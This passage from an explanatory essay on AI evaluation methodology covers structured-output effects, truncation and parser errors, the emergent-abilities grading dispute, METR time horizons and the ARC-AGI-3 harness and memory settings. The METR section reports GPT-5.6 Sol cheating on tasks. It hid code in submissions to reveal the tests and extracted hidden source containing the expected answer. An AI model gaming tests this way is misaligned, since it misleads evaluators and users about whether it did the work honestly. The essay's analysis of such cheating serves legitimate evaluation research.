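Unreadable answers are sometimes wrong as well as badly formatted. A fine-tuned version of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 6% on the same 50 cases, and 35 of its answers were unreadable. It would have scored 76% if all of those had been right, but only three of its 15 readable answers were right, and guessing would also give 20%. Before fine-tuning, the model had scored 46% with no unreadable answers. The fine-tuning may therefore have damaged its judgment as well as its formatting, though 15 answers are too few to be sure.

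### Does forced JSON make models reason worse?

A harness can prompt the model for JSON, or it can force the model to produce it through constrained decoding, where the software blocks any next token that would break the format at every step of generation. Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding lowers accuracy, and about which part of the procedure is responsible for any drop.

The loss is clearest when the format leaves no room for working. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on hard mathematics questions in several answer formats. When the harness forced the model to reply with a function call, which contains only fields for another program to use, its accuracy fell by 50 points to 10%. The model filled in the fields without writing any working first, and its median output fell from 752 tokens to 328. In a looser mode that required valid JSON but no particular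 fields, it lost nine points, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the 50-point loss therefore seems to come from the missing working.

When models do have room for working, the evidence conflicts. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that most open models were less accurate when they had to produce structured output, whether or not the software enforced it. It blames the request, because the model has to reason and keep the format valid at the same time. Verma tested the request and the enforcement separately, on 200 GSM8K questions with five runs each, and blames the enforcement. The scores were, in per cent:

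| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Verma's argument depends largely on the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The other two models lost only a few points when the software enforced the format, and both still did better with enforced JSON than with free text.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that if the prompt asks for the format the software enforces, enforcement removes only outputs that would have been invalid anyway. In its tests with matching prompts and formats, enforced output was consistently more accurate. The argument is sound if the grader gives invalid output no credit and blocking a token has no other effect. But the software blocks one token at a time, so a model that would have begun with a sentence of working may have to begin with a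 bracket instead, which affects everything it writes afterwards. This could explain Llama-3.1-8B's loss, as could a mismatch between Verma's prompt and the enforced format.

The studies agree more about the remedy. *The Format Tax* recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting models reason freely before they gave a structured answer, and *Constrained Decoding* also found that reasoning inside JSON can be worse than reasoning in free text. A low score under a forced format is therefore weak evidence about reasoning unless the model could work through the problem in free text first. Recent closed models, however, lost almost no accuracy in *The Format Tax*.

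In the first run of Verma's experiment, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% with free text, although it normally gets about 92% on these questions. Its reasoning mode was on, and its long working ran into the token limit. With reasoning off, it scored 90.9%. If the first score had been less obviously wrong, Verma might have mistaken the truncation for a large format effect and published it.

### Questions that lose their options

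A harness that divides work among several calls to a model can lose part of the question. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models with a "map-reduce" harness, in which one call splits the question into parts, several worker calls handle the parts, and a final call combines their replies. The first call usually left out the multiple-choice options, so the workers answered an open-ended question before the final call received the options. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 64.2%.

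To test whether the missing options were responsible, Gringras gave them back to the workers on 200 questions, half from TruthfulQA and half from a test of social bias. Claude Opus 4.6 got 189 right when asked directly, 157 with the map-reduce harness and 186 once the workers had the options. DeepSeek V3.2 got 162, 101 and 141 under the same three conditions. Two other models recovered 40% and 63% of their losses. Llama 4 Maverick recovered nothing, scoring 158 when asked directly and 143 with the harness, with or without the options.

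The missing options therefore explain much of the loss for four of the five models, although the new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, which may itself have helped. The remaining losses may come from splitting the question. They probably don't come from longer reasoning, because when Gringras asked models to reason step by step about a whole question, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points.

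These are safety tests, but the same fault would affect a reasoning test with multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, five models averaged 85.4% with the options and 76.2% without them. Part of that gap comes from three of the 50 questions, which referred to their options and so made no sense without them. Some models replied by asking for the missing information. When Gringras left those three questions out, the gap for models asked directly shrank from 8.8 points to 6.0. A different grader marked the open-ended answers, which may account for some of the rest.

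### Failures that a bigger budget doesn't fix

A larger reasoning budget helps only if the model was running out of tokens. When Preet and colleagues raised the budget of four models from 1,024 tokens to 8,192, accuracy rose by only 0.48 to 2.10 points. At the larger budget, the models used an average of 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, or 7% to 20% of the budget. A few responses could have been much longer than average, but they can't account for all the remaining failures. On four of the ten question sets, even the best combination of model and settings scored below 70%.

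Even when a model runs out of tokens, the limit may not be why it failed. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gave models tasks with more and more items until they failed. In 16 cases, a reasoning model failed because it used up its 8,192 tokens. When the researchers reran those cases with 32,768 tokens, some responses still hit the limit. These were on tasks just past the point where the model began to fail, not on the tasks with the most items. One model's median use rose from 1,400 tokens on the last ten tasks before that point to 21,000 on the next ten, and another's rose from 16,000 to the full 32,768. These models seem to have run out mainly because the tasks had become too hard for them.

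Some long responses are loops. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), 31 of 45,000 responses reached the limit of 65,536 tokens, and 25 of those ended by repeating the same passage or a single token. Halving the limit would have lost only seven correct answers. A higher limit wouldn't stop a loop, but other settings might. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026), MiniMax M2.5 looped and returned nothing on 27 of 1,500 calls at temperature zero. At the temperature its maker recommends, it finished 25 of the 27. Such a loop is a real failure under the tested settings, but it doesn't show that the model can't do the task.

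### Finding the cause in the logs

Most of these cases leave different traces. The software that runs a model usually reports a stop reason with each response: "stop" if the model ended by itself and "length" if it hit the limit. An evaluator who also keeps the token counts, the full output and the exact text sent to the model can narrow down the cause of a failure:

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to try |
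|---|---|---|
| "length", working still making progress | Budget too small, or task too hard | Rerun with a much larger budget |
| "length", same passage repeating | Loop | Rerun at the recommended temperature |
| "stop", answer in the text but none recorded | Parser | Score by hand or with a second parser |
| "stop", short output with no working | Format, or reasoning switched off | Let the model work in free text first |
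| "stop", clear but wrong answer | Faulty reasoning, or an incomplete question | Read the text the model received |
| No response | Time limit or server error | Rerun with a longer time limit |

Stop reasons are worth checking first because the check takes minutes and a high rate of "length" makes the other evidence hard to interpret. The output alone doesn't show whether the question was incomplete. In Gringras's map-reduce tests, 91.9% of the errors were confident wrong answers, with no sign that anything was missing.

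The logs can also be misleading. When Preet and colleagues requested no reasoning, GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of the questions, so the requested setting is no substitute for the token count. Some harnesses also make a model answer once its reasoning budget runs out, even if its working is incomplete. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), one model had to answer this way in 14% of its runs. It was right in 56.4% of those runs and 78.4% of the rest. The gap probably overstates the harm from cutting reasoning short, since harder questions tend to use up more of the budget.

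Evaluators also have to decide how to score responses that never reached an answer. In *Made in Hungary* (2026), 1,013 of 1,154 responses from the small model Racka-4B to one test were still in the reasoning stage at 8,192 tokens. The evaluators lacked the resources for a higher limit and treated these responses as empty. Counting such responses as wrong mixes truncation with bad reasoning. Leaving them out usually inflates the model's score, because the remaining questions are likely to be easier. Khedar and colleagues report both figures, which at least shows how much the choice affects the score.

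Finding parser errors requires reading the responses. MedVision is a benchmark of medical image measurements, and its documentation, *LLM-judge output parsing*, describes scoring every response twice, first with a strict parser that accepts only answers inside the required tags, then with a language model that looks for the answer anywhere in the text. The gap between the two scores estimates how much of the failure was due to formatting. The language model can also make mistakes, so someone should still check a random sample of the failures by hand. If a sample of 50 contains no misread answers, the true share of failures that were misread is probably below 6%, because a share that high would produce such a sample less than one time in 20.

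The sample should include some responses marked correct, because a parser can also give credit wrongly. In one of Verma's runs, Qwen3-8B had reasoning mode on and a 256-token budget. Every response ended before the answer began, yet the model scored 8.4%. The parser must have given credit for numbers in the unfinished working.

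## Grading rules: sudden abilities and disputed successes

In two well-known disputes about grading, researchers graded the same outputs under different rules and got very different results. The first is about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. The second is about a model that broke the rules of its test. Its estimated ability rose more than twentyfold when researchers counted the rule-breaking attempts as successes.

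### Smooth progress that looks like a jump

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that extending the trend in smaller models' scores would not predict such an ability. Arithmetic was a prominent example. The smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no long sums right, and the largest did much better. The idea matters for safety because a dangerous ability might appear with as little warning.

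Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, suspected that the grading made abilities seem to appear suddenly. They compared exact matching, which gives no credit unless every token is right, with token edit distance, which counts the tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer.

Suppose six models, A to F, each bigger than the last, multiply numbers whose products have ten digits, with one token per digit. A model's loss on a digit is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct digit. Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow, so let it halve from each model to the next. If errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is *p*¹⁰, just as for a list of Tower of Hanoi moves.

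| Model | Loss per digit | Digits right | Wrong digits per answer | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | under 0.001% |
| B | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| C | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| D | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 13.5% |
| E | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 36.8% |
| F | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 60.7% |

No model in the table does anything new. Yet on a test of 100 questions, A and B would almost certainly score zero, and C would get about two right. If a company had released only A, B and F, its graph would show 0, 0 and about 61. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute apparently sudden abilities to the same combination of a harsh grading rule, too few questions and too few models. The GPT-3 family they tested had only four sizes, and the largest was 26 times as big as the next.

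They gave those four models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact matching, accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump as the models got larger, but when they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, scores improved smoothly. When they generated more questions, even the small models beat chance under exact matching. More questions won't always be enough, though, because Model A would need about nine million to get one right.

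To see how common the effect was, they searched BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models with 39 preferred scoring rules. They looked for cases in which a model family's scores made one large jump and otherwise hardly moved. At most five of the 39 rules produced any. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Wei compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under one of two rules, exact matching or multiple-choice grading, which gives credit only if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option.

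The rescored arithmetic is better evidence than the 92%, which would mean less if most BIG-Bench results used those two rules anyway. Chance could also produce some of the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues point to the many combinations of task, rule and model family. They estimate about a million, although their figures of 220 tasks, 40 rules and 10 model families multiply to 88,000. Even 88,000 graphs should include some odd ones.

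Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. Image-recognition networks get steadily better at reading handwritten digits as they grow. When the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole group of digits right, the improvement became sudden.

### Thresholds that survive a finer measure

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quoted Schaeffer as saying that the mirage exists only because of the programmers' choice of metric. The paper more cautiously says that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly leaves open the possibility of real ones.

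As part of their evidence, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models on four multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives the options and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. A lower score is better. However, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that this score can improve while a model learns nothing about the questions. If there are four options and each is correct equally often, a model that is always certain of the first averages 1.5 and a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

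Du and colleagues therefore count only scores better than 0.75 as progress on such questions. When they applied the equivalent baselines to the LaMDA graphs, only the largest model beat guessing, so the jump reappeared. However, they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores.

The researchers also trained more than 30 models of their own, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and compared them by training loss instead of size. On eight of 12 question sets, accuracy rose steadily from the start. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were the exam collections MMLU and C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese. On the two exam collections, the threshold remained when they measured the probability of the correct option, which has no cut-off. The multiple-choice format is an unlikely cause, because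 accuracy on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start.

This is good evidence that grading doesn't create every threshold, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning. Du and colleagues used the continuous measures only on the exams. They graded GSM8K, which needs several steps of calculation, by exact match, so Schaeffer's explanation could still hold there. They also found a bend in the curve, after which scores rise gradually, rather than a sudden jump. The bend is still hard to forecast, because the flat part of the curve doesn't show where it will come.

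Real jumps may also come from luck in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared many training runs that differed only in their random seeds. The results fell into two clusters, roughly those that had learned the task and those that hadn't. For small models trained on addition, the clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with the loss on the worst token in each answer. This loss is still a strict measure, since one bad token sets the score, but it has no threshold that could split the runs in two. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, describes a similar result on MMLU.

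If the share of successful training runs rises smoothly with model size, a company that trains each size only once will still see a sudden jump, and the size at which it appears will depend partly on luck. A single large model's failure may therefore reflect its particular training run more than its size. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

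### When nearly right is still wrong

A user may not care that a model is improving smoothly. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person. Model D in the table gets 82% of its digits right, but more than six in seven of its products are wrong. For someone who relies on those products, the jump is real, because models go from useless to useful over a fairly small range of sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best measure depends on what people want, and they knew of no study of whether human judgments have such thresholds.

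Partial credit can also overstate a model's ability. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and a rough estimate often gives the first digit. A model that has learned these two shortcuts gets some credit on every question, even if it can't multiply. Partial credit shows progress that exact matching hides, but some of that progress may not be in the ability the test is meant to measure.

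The same choice arises with current models. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. An employer deciding whether to hand over the work needs to know whether the models met that standard. Someone predicting when a model will pass also needs to know how close each one came, which a pass-or-fail grade doesn't show. An evaluator can grade the same outputs both ways and publish both results.

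### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 50% time horizon

In June 2026 the dispute was over which outputs counted as successes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task they can handle. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and models are usually several times faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. A model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of success against task length to find where it crosses 50%.

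A model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, doesn't show whether the model is unreliable or can't do certain tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Buntz (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledged cheating in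 its system card.

METR normally marks such attempts as failures. It also tried two other rules:

| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The choice of grading rule can greatly change a model's estimated performance. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 12 hours. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either about the same or more than 20 times as high, depending on the rule. The top of the widest interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

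### Why METR trusted none of the three

A change in grading can move the estimate so far because of the shape of METR's curve. The curve is logistic, so the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks. The curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 13 hours. If the model completes 70% of the eight-hour tasks instead, the crossing moves to about 30 hours, and at 80% it moves to about 280. The last ten points have such a large effect because the curve is then nearly flat, so tasks must be much longer before the success rate falls to 50%.

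Only failures on long tasks can keep the estimate low. METR had already warned that its suite gave unreliable estimates above 16 hours, and 270 hours is far above that.

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval around the 71-hour estimate is so wide. It may also bias the estimate. If the model cheated more often on tasks that were hard to solve honestly, the remaining attempts came disproportionately from tasks it was better at, much as leaving out truncated answers tends to leave the easier questions. METR doesn't report whether this happened.

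The 11.3-hour figure follows METR's usual rule and has the narrowest interval, but it depends on how well reviewers detect cheating. Any cheating they miss counts as a success, while any they catch counts as a failure even if the model could have solved the task honestly. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so a different prompt might change the measured horizon even if the model stayed the same.

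Besides cheating, the limits of the task suite added uncertainty. METR (2026) had reported in January that its error bars, historically about a factor of two in each direction, were widening as models approached the top of the suite. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence for setting an upper limit.

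METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, so the conclusion is only as reliable as that evidence. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report, though METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

METR has since revised its tests, as described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should help with the upper limit, but graders still have to decide how to count a forbidden solution. Open-ended tasks also bring back the problem of coarse grades. In one of them, models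 designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. That grade alone doesn't show whether a design needed one correction or was hopeless.

### Can it, will it, and did it follow the rules?

Suppose a model attempts one task six times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails once, and gets past the tests by cheating three times. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 83% if it counts as success, and 67% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out.

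The 33% is the relevant figure for a customer who wants legitimate work, because it shows what the model will do under these instructions. The 83% shows how often the model can get a passing grade by any means, which a security team might well care about, since finding an exploit also takes skill. The 67% covers only the attempts in which the model didn't cheat. It matches the model's honest ability only if the model would have done about as well on the other attempts without cheating.

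None of the three figures shows whether the model could have solved the task honestly when it cheated. Its honest success rate is 83% if it could have done so every time and 33% if it never could. The evaluator can find out by closing the loophole and running the task again. The evaluator should also check that the instructions clearly ruled out the method, because a model that uses a permitted shortcut breaks no rule.

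Other graders can also measure something other than what the reader has in mind. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, which suggests that work can pass the tests without being usable. ARC-AGI-3 squares a measure of efficiency, so a player that finishes a game slowly can still get a low score.

These faults need a different remedy from the one in the arithmetic dispute. There, exact matching was too coarse to show partial ability, but the saved outputs still contained the digits, so Schaeffer and colleagues only had to regrade them. An attempt that ended in cheating contains no honest solution to regrade, so the evaluator needs new attempts.

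## ARC-AGI-3: what the model is allowed to remember

Critics of ARC-AGI-3 objected to how little a model could remember from one move to the next. Memory changes how a model plays, so regrading old attempts could not settle this dispute either, and the games had to be run again. With more memory, one model's score roughly tripled, and a later model's rose from 62.7% to almost 100%.

### Games without instructions

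Each game in *ARC-AGI-3* shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern in the top left corner, but gets no instructions. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

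ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. The ARC Prize Foundation scores commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games, which it has to send to the companies' servers, and keeps another 55 fully private for a competition.

Members of the public tried the games at a test centre in San Francisco and received a fee plus $5 for each game they won. About ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. It calls these games "100% solvable", though a game can qualify even if most people fail it. The results for the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l won it, but only two of 14 won bp35.

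Human failures depend on conditions too. Players had at least 20 minutes per game, but half of the failed attempts across all the candidate games lasted less than six minutes, so many of those players probably gave up.

### How the score works

The score for a level compares the player's number of actions, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the baseline for a level at the median among people who finished it, or the slower of the middle two if an even number finished. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, with zero for unfinished levels. This score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the player finished. The overall score is the average over all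 games.

In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. A player who finishes only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as the human, gets (1/2)² = 0.25 on each. The game score is (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15 = 10%, although the player finished 60% of the levels. With as many actions as the human, the same three levels would earn 40%. A player who finished all five levels using about 3.2 times as many actions as the human would also score 10%, so the score alone doesn't show whether a player failed to finish the game or finished it inefficiently.

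The harness also stops a model that uses five times the baseline number of actions on a level. Because the levels come in order, the model then can't play the later ones, which carry more weight. The Foundation calls the effect on scores negligible because a level finished that late would earn at most 4%, but that figure leaves out the later levels. In the five-level game, a player who took six times the baseline on level 1 and then played at human speed would score 0 instead of more than 93%, though such players may be rare.

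The scoring formula has changed since the launch. The baseline was originally the second-best of ten players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained, and no level could score above 100%. In one game, an unlucky early choice could put that baseline out of a player's reach, however well they played afterwards. ARC Prize therefore moved the baseline to the median and raised the cap to 115%, which added about half a point to scores. The formula in the April version of *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, so a level could score as much as 132%. In the current documentation, the cap applies after squaring.

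momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objects that the Foundation chose games people can finish, took the baseline only from those who finished, and then punished anything slower. On this view the contrast between "100%" for humans and under 1% for AI is close to an artefact. The objection is right about the 100%, which is a ceiling by definition and no measure of the people tested. OpenAI later estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. But the gap between 48% and 1% was still very large.

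### A short prompt and a short memory

In the official March 2026 set-up, every model received the same short prompt and had no tools. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game and should win, asked for an action, and added, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%.

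Reasoning models do most of their thinking in private working before the visible reply, and the harness did not carry that working forward to the next turn. Suppose a model playing cd82 works out that one key turns the container and that the container must face the right way before the dip. It replies with the key and a few words. Its next input contains the new grid, its past moves and those few words, but not the plan. The model could have kept the plan by writing it in its reply. The prompt included a statement that the reply would be carried forward, but no warning that the private working would be lost.

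The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most 42 grids fit. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of the game vc33, so a model that took as many would no longer have the start of the level in its history by the time it finished.

ARC Prize describes people and models as having had identical information, which is fair for what both knew before the first move. During play, however, people could remember their private thoughts from earlier moves. Firestone's guideline of giving people the machine's limits suggests a control that lets people keep only a written note and the last few dozen grids between moves. ARC Prize's human study did not include this condition.

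### The case against harnesses

The Foundation says that its official scores use no harness, but the prompt, history window and action limit amount to a small one. It rejects larger harnesses because people can build their own knowledge of the games into them, and the score then partly measures what those people know. To show how far this can go, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

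It also hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses while they could see only three games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that performance on games the builders had seen does not carry over to unseen ones, and that neither the models' perception of the grid nor the interface format limits their performance.

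The example doesn't support the first conclusion well. The builders' three games were ls20, ft09 and vc33, so tr87 was also an unseen game, and the harness carried over to it almost perfectly. The harness failed on bp35, but so did 12 of the 14 people who tried that game.

The second conclusion has a different weakness. The Duke harness let the model run Python code on the record of past grids, so the model didn't have to read them as plain text. The model's success on tr87 shows that it could be solved through the interface, but the model may still have had trouble perceiving the grids, which the code let it avoid.

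### Errors in the replays

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked for reasoning errors in 160 replays. AI coding agents first compared each model's working with a written solution to each game, and people then checked the findings. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Opus 4.7 0.18%.

The most common error was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint, but it never combined the two observations. Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about matching keys, as the arcade game Breakout. Sometimes a model won a level despite misunderstanding the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported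 its character. It kept that assumption in the second level, where acting on it no longer worked, and never recovered.

GPT-5.5 often named the right idea and then reopened the question. In one game, its interpretation drifted through Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. A model might behave this way if it lost its earlier reasoning and had to interpret the game afresh on every turn. The ka59 failure doesn't fit this explanation, because Opus 4.7 carried a wrong idea forward.

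GPT-5.5's ordinary runs returned no private reasoning, so the Foundation analysed a separate run in an "analysis mode" that produced fuller descriptions. If those descriptions were part of the visible reply, the harness would have carried them forward, and the model would have had more in its context in that run than in the runs that scored 0.43%.

### Two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol set the official record with 7.8% on the semi-private games. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter post on that result, raised the possibility that such scores would seem unimportant once models had better memories. At the end of July, OpenAI said the model already had a better memory, but the harness had not used it.

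OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a rerun of the public games with two features of the company's API. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from turn to turn, and compaction condenses a long history where the official harness would cut off the oldest part. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to work out each game from scratch before every move. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved any level beyond the first.

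This comparison should start from 13.3%, because the official 7.8% comes from different games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* soon compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just scored, even though Opus 5's score was an official one on the semi-private games. The Foundation's documents conflict on which set is easier. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the public games materially easier, while ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now calls them harder. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the claim that the public games are easier.

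François Chollet, who co-founded the Foundation, accepted much of OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he still rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any of the company's customers can use. He said that using different settings for different companies is "a potential parity issue", but a tolerable one if testers report the settings and the cost. This was not entirely a change of position, because *ARC-AGI-3* had already said that the best general ideas from harness research would end up inside companies' own products, as step-by-step reasoning had, and that the Foundation would test whatever those products contained.

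### Two labelled harnesses

In September the Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness adds the company's own retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on the semi-private games at six settings for reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
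|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the figures are 62.7% and 98.6%. The Foundation doesn't average over repeated runs, so differences of a point or two in the right-hand column mean little.

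Reasoning effort mattered much more without the memory features than with them, when it hardly mattered. This fits OpenAI's explanation, because a model that has to work out the game again on every turn needs more thought per turn. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. This may be because a model with its private reasoning turned off thinks in the visible reply, which the harness preserves, but that is only a guess about a single run.

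The bottom row also helps to separate the effects of the two features. OpenAI had added them one after the other and described an improvement from each, but published only a combined score. With reasoning set to "none", the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. If that setting really switches off private reasoning, there was no reasoning to retain, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must account for nearly all of the rise. Losing access to old moves may therefore have hurt Astra's score more than losing its private reasoning. This argument depends on the setting working, however, and models sometimes reason even when asked not to, as GPT-5 did in Preet and colleagues' tests.

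### What newer models explain

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, puts the matter more strongly in the headline than the evidence allows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of memory features in July and reached 38.3%. And models have improved greatly in the official harness itself, as the semi-private scores show:

| Model | Official or Standard harness | With provider's memory features |
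|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The December figures for the Standard harness come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Fable 5.2's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which evidently lists each model's best score, so Fable 5.2 presumably had the memory features. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a result only for the second-highest effort setting, so Opus 5 might have scored higher than 30.2% at the highest. The Decoder also says it is unresolved whether the Foundation reached OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If it did, the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol partly reflects the interface.

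The company's memory features removed a much larger share of the newer model's shortfall. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol was 86.7 points short of full marks on the public games, and the features recovered 25 of those points, or 29%. In September, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort was 37.3 points short on the semi-private games, and the features recovered 35.9, or 96%. The two sets of games differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but something about the newer model made the restored memory much more useful.

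Newer models also seem to cope better without help. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes in the Standard harness were unusually dense, recording positions, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up as it played. Opus 5, the previous leader, had also put games into algebraic notation. Better note-taking may therefore explain part of the rise in the Standard column. Whether it counts as better reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined, as it did for keeping one's place in a list in the Tower of Hanoi.

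### Adding code

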